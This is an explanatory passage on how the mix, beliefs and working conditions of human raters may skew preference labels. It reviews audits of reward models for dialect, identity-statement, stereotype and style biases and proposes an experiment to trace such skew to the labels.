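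Neither mix is automatically right. If 80 percent of the chatbot's users also belong to group X, the individual labels accurately describe what users prefer, but the other two methods exaggerate that preference. On other questions, a small group's view may deserve extra weight. Fleisig and colleagues argue this for statements that may harm a group, since its members bear the harm and probably know most about it. Ordinary voting gives such a group little influence. If 10 percent of raters belong to it, they will form a majority on fewer than 1 in 100 randomly drawn panels of five.

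Kirk and colleagues used data from PRISM's US participants to simulate letting a sample of raters choose one language model for everybody, then measured how highly other people had rated that model. Compared with models chosen by samples of 100 representative raters, those chosen by samples of 100 White raters did slightly better with the US sample as a whole but worse with non-White participants, a loss that an average over all users would have hidden. Even the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of being a participant's first choice among the models they saw.

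Skew from the mix of raters is easy to mistake for statistical discrimination, because both tend to appear on open-ended questions and disappear on arithmetic ones. Two checks could help tell them apart. Giving raters better information about quality should reduce only the skew that comes from a belief about the cue. Reweighting the labels to represent a different mix of raters should change the skew caused by the mix, but would do little if every group held the same belief.

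### Tired or distressed raters

Raters' working conditions could also shift many labels in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress or distress changes what raters reward, for instance by making them favour responses that offer quick and strong emotional validation. They include a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not shown that the effect occurs. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than those who compare AI responses. The strain might carry over if the same workers do both jobs.

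Collecting more labels would not remove such an effect if the conditions persisted, and checks of agreement between raters could miss it. The same is true of a belief that some raters share.

This hypothesis matters for demographic comparisons because working conditions can differ between groups. If a company gives its raters in one country longer shifts or more disturbing material, their labels may differ from those of raters elsewhere for reasons unrelated to culture or belief. Comparing each rater's choices early and late in a shift, on randomly ordered pairs, would help separate the effects of working conditions from those of culture or belief. Public preference data often lacks the necessary records of who made each choice, when, and what they had been working on.

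## What audits of reward models show, and why they are weak evidence about labels

Public datasets often leave out who made each label, so many researchers instead study the reward models trained on those labels. Anyone can download an open reward model and compare its scores for two texts that differ only in a group cue. Such an audit would be an easy way to find label skew if reward models accurately reproduced their raters' preferences. Several audits have found that scores vary with dialect or stated identity. But the differences aren't always in the direction that prejudice among raters would suggest, and they may not come from the raters.

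### The same response in two dialects

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a standard set of prompts, each paired with a better and a worse response. They used software to translate the texts into African American English, with ten rules for grammar and ten for respelling words to reflect pronunciation. They first removed items that contained code, because translating a program's keywords could break it. This cut the set from 2,985 items to 1,843. The filter also looked for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, so it probably removed some mathematics too. The audit can't show whether dialect gaps are smaller on tasks with right or wrong answers, because much of that material was removed and the results aren't reported separately for each kind of task.

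On average, the models scored the better response higher in 78 percent of the original pairs and 74 percent of the translated ones. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. If every pair had the same quality gap, the drop would correspond to a loss of about 30 percent of signal precision under the earlier formula for an unbiased rater.

If translation changed both responses equally, a fixed penalty on the dialect would cancel out and leave accuracy unchanged. But translation sometimes changed only one response. For the prompt "Divide 45 by 9", the correct response became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", while the wrong response, "22.5", stayed the same. One model scored the wrong answer higher, although it had scored the correct one higher in standard English. The lower accuracy therefore probably reflects both less ability to judge text in the dialect and a penalty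 on the dialect or its spelling.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the standard and translated versions directly, and all 17 models scored the standard versions higher on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The user's dialect made little difference. When only the response changed, the average effect size in favour of standard English was 0.57 after a prompt in African American English and 0.62 after a standard one. If these effect sizes are in standard deviations of the score differences, and the differences are normally distributed, the standard response would score higher about 72 percent of the time after the first kind of prompt and 73 percent after the second. An evaluator who wanted replies to match the user's way of writing would have produced a much larger difference between the two kinds of prompt.

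It is less clear that the models were reacting to African American English. The respelling rules turned "types" into "tops", "birth" into "buth" and "make" into "mac". A phrase like "other tops of financial crimes" may deserve a low score because it is garbled. Speakers of the dialect had earlier rated text from the respelling software 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

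The results were mixed for 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets in African American English alongside standard rewrites. Nine models scored the African American English versions higher, six scored the standard versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts, so they were unlike what reward models normally score. The original text was in standard English in RewardBench but in dialect in the human-written pairs, so a general tendency to score originals above rewrites could explain part of the difference in results. As Mire and colleagues suggest, settling this would require speakers of the dialect to write full prompts and responses in both versions.

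### Reasoning problems with right answers

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, covered tasks with checkable answers, which the earlier audit mostly left out. Ten reward models scored correct answers to about 1,200 reasoning problems. Each problem was written in both standard American English and African American English, and the answer was the same for both versions. The table shows the average score with the standard version minus the average with the dialect version. The *t* value is that difference divided by its standard error.

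| Kind of problem | Standard minus dialect | *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.43 | 13.7 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 | 1.2 |
| Logic | −0.08 | −2.9 |
| Planning | −0.14 | −4.9 |

The effects are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The models use very different scales, so those with the widest range of scores influence these averages most. Elle reports that all ten models changed direction from one kind of problem to another, but gives the figures for each kind only as averages across models.

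The largest gap is on programming problems, where tests can show whether an answer works. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that skew fades on checkable tasks, because the dialect was in the problem, not the answer. A gap that applies equally to both answers would cancel in a preference label, as a belief about the user would, but it would remain when a developer compares scores across prompts.

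Also, these reward models score a program by reading it, without running any tests, so they may have a poor signal of whether it works even though this could be checked. Elle's results are a reason not to assume that the signal is precise just because the task is programming or mathematics, but they don't refute the prediction.

A noisier signal for one dialect could explain why the gap changes direction. A reward model that interpreted problems written in that dialect less accurately would score answers that look good too low and answers that look poor too high, as would a rater who reads the dialect less well.

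This explanation requires correct answers to look good in programming and poor in planning. Elle's tests of language models make that plausible. Models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning solved 55 to 92 percent of the standard programming problems but at most 17 percent of the planning problems. A reward model that also scores an answer without working through the problem might recognise a correct program but not a correct plan. However, Elle scored only correct answers. Scoring wrong ones too would test the explanation, because a noisier signal should reverse the gap when an answer looks bad, while a fixed penalty on the dialect should leave it unchanged.

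Elle also tested whether reward models penalise dialect words themselves. Each model scored single words and word fragments as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Words and fragments that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored on average 0.27 standard deviations higher than those that appeared only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless".

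That result makes a blanket penalty on dialect vocabulary unlikely, but it is weak evidence about whole responses. "Calculate" is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a low score for it need not reflect how the model scores standard English in general. Raters' labels are also unlikely to contain clear guidance on such a question.

### Statements of identity

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained their own reward models, which let them compare the effects of different preference data. They used seven starting models and two datasets: the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which consists of Reddit comments with preferences inferred from upvotes, and Anthropic's collection of AI responses and human choices. They then put a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." in front of each response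 and measured how the models' choices changed.

In one case study, researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 7B on comments from a Reddit forum for legal advice. They then gave the model two copies of the same comment, each with a different statement in front. The model scored the copy with "I am a woman." higher than the one with "I am a man." 90 percent of the time, and the copy with "I am black." higher than the one with "I am white." 79 percent of the time.

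These win rates make the bias look stronger than it is. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so a statement that adds even 0.01 points will decide every comparison between otherwise identical comments. The effect was much smaller when the comments differed. Without any statements, the model gave the comment that was more popular with Reddit voters the higher score 79 percent of the time. That rose to 85 percent when the more popular comment had the statement about being a woman and the other had the one about being a man, and fell to 70 percent when the team swapped the statements. Averaged over both arrangements, the comment with "I am a woman." won 57 percent of the time, about 7 points above an even split, compared with 40 points for identical comments.

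The direction of the bias depended on the training data, as this table shows.

| Training data | Gender statements, highest first | Race statements, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments and upvotes | Woman, man, no statement | Black, Hispanic, white, no statement |
| Anthropic's AI responses and human choices | No statement, woman, man | No statement and white about equal, Hispanic, Black |

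The order for race was less consistent across models than the order for gender, and in Anthropic's data the statements about women and men were close together. Still, "no statement" moved from last to first. One reason may be that people on Reddit often say who they are when giving advice, while an AI assistant that claims to be a woman is saying something false. A rater could reasonably mark the assistant down for the false claim without holding any belief about women.

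The preference for "I am a woman." on Reddit is also hard to interpret as a belief that women give better legal advice. Voters may have liked comments that drew on personal experience, and the reward model may have learned to reward any sentence that sounds like the start of such a comment. The bias would then come from voters' choices even though no voter had considered the commenter's gender.

Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect by adding to the training data. For each pair of responses, they made three extra versions with randomly chosen identity statements in front of the responses and kept the original label, so the statements carried no information about which response was preferred. After training on the larger set, identity statements changed the model's accuracy much less, and its overall accuracy was almost the same as before. Training with statements about race also made a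 model less sensitive to statements about gender, though less than training with gender statements did.

This remedy should work whatever caused the bias, so its success is not evidence that raters caused it. A developer could try something similar for dialect by randomly translating responses between dialects and keeping the labels. But that would assume nobody's preference depends on dialect, and Black Americans' ratings of dialect chatbots show that many people's do.

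### Stereotypes and missing facts

The BBQ dataset comes close to testing for statistical discrimination directly. Its questions invite a stereotyped answer, and they come in versions with and without the fact that settles the matter. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. A longer version adds that the Christian confessed. The possible answers are the Muslim, the Christian or "unknown". An evaluator who uses beliefs about groups to fill in missing information should favour the stereotyped answer more often when the confession is left out.

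Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave these questions to seven open reward models and treated the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Some models usually picked the correct answer, two leaned towards stereotyped answers, and two leaned towards "unknown". But the study sorts the results by which answer was correct. It does not report how often each model chose the stereotype with and without the deciding fact, which is the comparison that would test the theory.

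Another problem is that one model, called Beaver, seems to make little use of the fact. In counts that seem to come from questions that included the fact, Beaver gave the stereotyped answer the higher score in 50 percent of the cases where the fact supported it and 60 percent of the cases where the fact contradicted it. These counts leave out the "unknown" answers, which Beaver never chose. If Beaver makes so little use of the fact, its scores can't show whether better information reduces reliance on stereotypes.

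Elle's 2025 study also compared the models' scores for survey answers with the opinions of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The ranking of groups from best to worst match was quite similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best matches were with people from the South and people with less formal education, while groups with strong political ideologies were among the worst.

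A reward model that gives every answer a similar score could produce part of this ranking, so the ranking does not show that Southern raters shaped the labels. Elle converted each model's scores into a distribution over the possible answers. If the scores are similar, that distribution is nearly flat, and it will most closely match the opinions of whichever group is most divided. On a yes-or-no question, for example, an even split is closer to a group that divides 55 to 45 than to one that divides 90 to 10. People with strong ideologies tend to agree with one another, so a nearly flat distribution would match their opinions less closely.

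### How a reward model can differ from its raters

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a large amount of text, so it may treat dialects differently before it learns from any preference labels. In the 2026 study, Elle measured how well nine language models that had not yet been trained on human preferences predicted the wording of the reasoning problems. All nine predicted the African American English versions less well. On average, they assigned each word or fragment about 43 percent less probability in the dialect version than in the standard one.

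The starting model can affect which dialect scores higher. The research institute Ai2 built one reward model from the basic version of Llama 8B and another from a version that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. The first scored answers to standard problems 0.41 points higher, while the second scored answers to dialect problems 0.19 points higher. If Ai2 trained both on the same preference data, the raters who labeled that data can't have caused the reversal.

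Kumar and colleagues found evidence that the preference data matters too. Before training, they asked each starting model which of two responses was better, and the models disagreed about identity statements. One strongly favoured "white" over "Hispanic", for instance, and another did the opposite. After training on Reddit data, the models' preferences became much more alike, so the researchers conclude that most of the bias comes from the dataset. That seems right for these statements and this data, but the two measurements are not strictly comparable, because the researchers questioned the starting models in words and read numerical scores from the trained ones.

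But besides supplying labels, a dataset determines which prompts and responses the model sees and which features happen to occur together. If the more careful comments on a forum also tend to be more personal, voters who judge only how careful a comment is will still produce labels that reward personal comments. Kumar and colleagues show that the models learned from something in the data to respond to identity statements, but not that voters responded to those statements.

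Raters may have had little chance to influence how these models score African American English, because the training data seems to contain little of it. Mire and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how closely the models' public training data resembled the dialect. Average scores were between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the 0.06 for ordinary RewardBench responses and far below the 0.39 for the human-written texts in African American English. The estimate excludes training data that was not public.

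If hardly any responses in the training data were in African American English, raters hardly ever chose between the two dialects. The penalty on translated text must then have come mostly from the starting model or from a preference the reward model learned from other comparisons. Raters may have consistently rejected responses with spelling mistakes, and a reward model that learned this would also give lower scores to text containing "deh" and "buth". Those raters' labels would not be skewed against the dialect, because they had hardly ever judged it.

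For the same reason, a developer can't use a clean audit of its reward model to show that its raters are unbiased. If raters would reject African American English nine times out of ten but only see responses in standard English, their labels won't show this bias. A reward model trained on those labels could still treat the two dialects equally.

Some reward models also learn from labels that no human made. At least six of the models that Mire and colleagues tested used a version of UltraFeedback, a dataset whose ratings come from GPT-4. Two of them listed no other preference data, and they still scored standard English above the translated dialect, with effect sizes of 0.48 and 0.93. Human raters may have influenced GPT-4 during its training, but they did not compare the responses in this dataset. So a reward model can show a sizeable dialect gap even when its listed preference data contains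 no human choices.

RewardBench's labels are only partly human. In some pairs, the "better" response is the one from the stronger language model. A fall in accuracy on those pairs means the reward model's choices matched this rule less often, which doesn't necessarily mean they moved away from people's preferences.

### Small preferences that become large ones

Even when raters cause a bias, the reward model may have it to a different degree. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. They had a language model rewrite responses to increase one feature at a time. People then judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three votes per pair, and the researchers compared the majority choices with those of reward models.

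On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The choices of the reward models and AI judges in the study differed from the human majority's in 39 percent of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the majority's more than half the time. An auditor who saw only the models' choices would have concluded that people like jargon and vague answers, though they mostly did not on these pairs.

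The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4 percent of the time, a lead of 0.18 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. A reward model that learned exactly that lead would choose the response with jargon every time the two were otherwise equal. An audit that counted its choices would find a skew of 50 percentage points from an even split, compared with 4.4 in the labels, even though the model had copied the labels perfectly.

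The same arithmetic applies to group cues. If responses in a dialect win 45 percent of the time against equally good standard ones, a faithful reward model will score the dialect response lower in every such pair. Auditors could avoid this distortion by reporting the difference in scores and converting it into a win rate with the Bradley-Terry formula. The conversion works only for models whose scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, and it can't be done from effect sizes in standard deviations alone.

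Counting choices exaggerates a preference but doesn't reverse it, so it can't explain all of Bharadwaj's results. On the same pairs, people tended to reject features that the models tended to choose. The models may have scored jargon highly because it often appeared alongside expertise in training, whereas people could see that the rewritten response had only added jargon.

Reward models exaggerated human preferences for only some of the five features. They chose responses with list formatting about as often as people did, and excessively agreeable ones somewhat less often. An auditor therefore can't correct for exaggeration by dividing every gap by the same number. None of the features is demographic, so it remains uncertain how strongly reward models would exaggerate a dislike of a dialect.

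Correcting a reward model without knowing what people prefer can make it disagree with them more. To correct their reward models, the researchers trained them on extra pairs in which the response with more of a feature always lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, but it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for list formatting and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for excessive agreement, because the models had not favoured those features more than people did. A developer who trained a reward model to favour African American English could overcorrect in the same way.

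### Tracing a skew to the labels

Researchers could find out how much of a gap comes from labels by training the same starting model twice on the same texts and changing only the labels. None of these audits did this. Kumar and colleagues came closest by training the same starting models on different datasets, but those datasets differed in their prompts and responses as well as in the people who judged them.

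A suitable experiment might use 2,000 prompts, each with two equally accurate responses written by fluent speakers, one in standard American English and one in African American English. A random half of the raters would see the responses as written. The other half would see both responses in standard American English, and the researchers would apply those raters' choices to the original pairs. The researchers would then add each set of labels to the same ordinary preference data and train a separate reward model on each combined dataset.

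Suppose raters who see the dialect choose the standard response 56 percent of the time, and raters who don't see it do so 50 percent of the time. With one label per pair in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A reward model that copied its labels faithfully would give standard responses a scoring lead 0.24 points larger if trained on the first group's labels than if trained on the second's.

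If the actual leads were 0.7 and 0.5, the labels would account for the 0.2-point difference, roughly as expected. The other 0.5 would come from the starting model or the ordinary preference data, and the even split in the second set would have failed to remove it. Leads of 0.9 and 0.1 would mean that the first model had exaggerated the skew in its labels. An ordinary audit of the first model alone would show a large lead in both cases, so it could not distinguish between them.

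A third group of raters could test the theory. They would see the dialect and an expert's verdict that both responses were equally accurate. If the first group had relied on a belief about accuracy, the third group's choices should split almost evenly. Researchers could repeat this with programs and short stories, keeping the quality gap equally small in both.

They would also need to train each reward model several times, because two training runs on identical data can produce different scores by chance. Elle's budget did not allow repeated runs of every experiment, even though the 2026 study involved no training. Retraining is needed only to measure how much of a skew reaches the reward model. The raters' choices in the first stage would show, at much lower cost, whether the labels are skewed.
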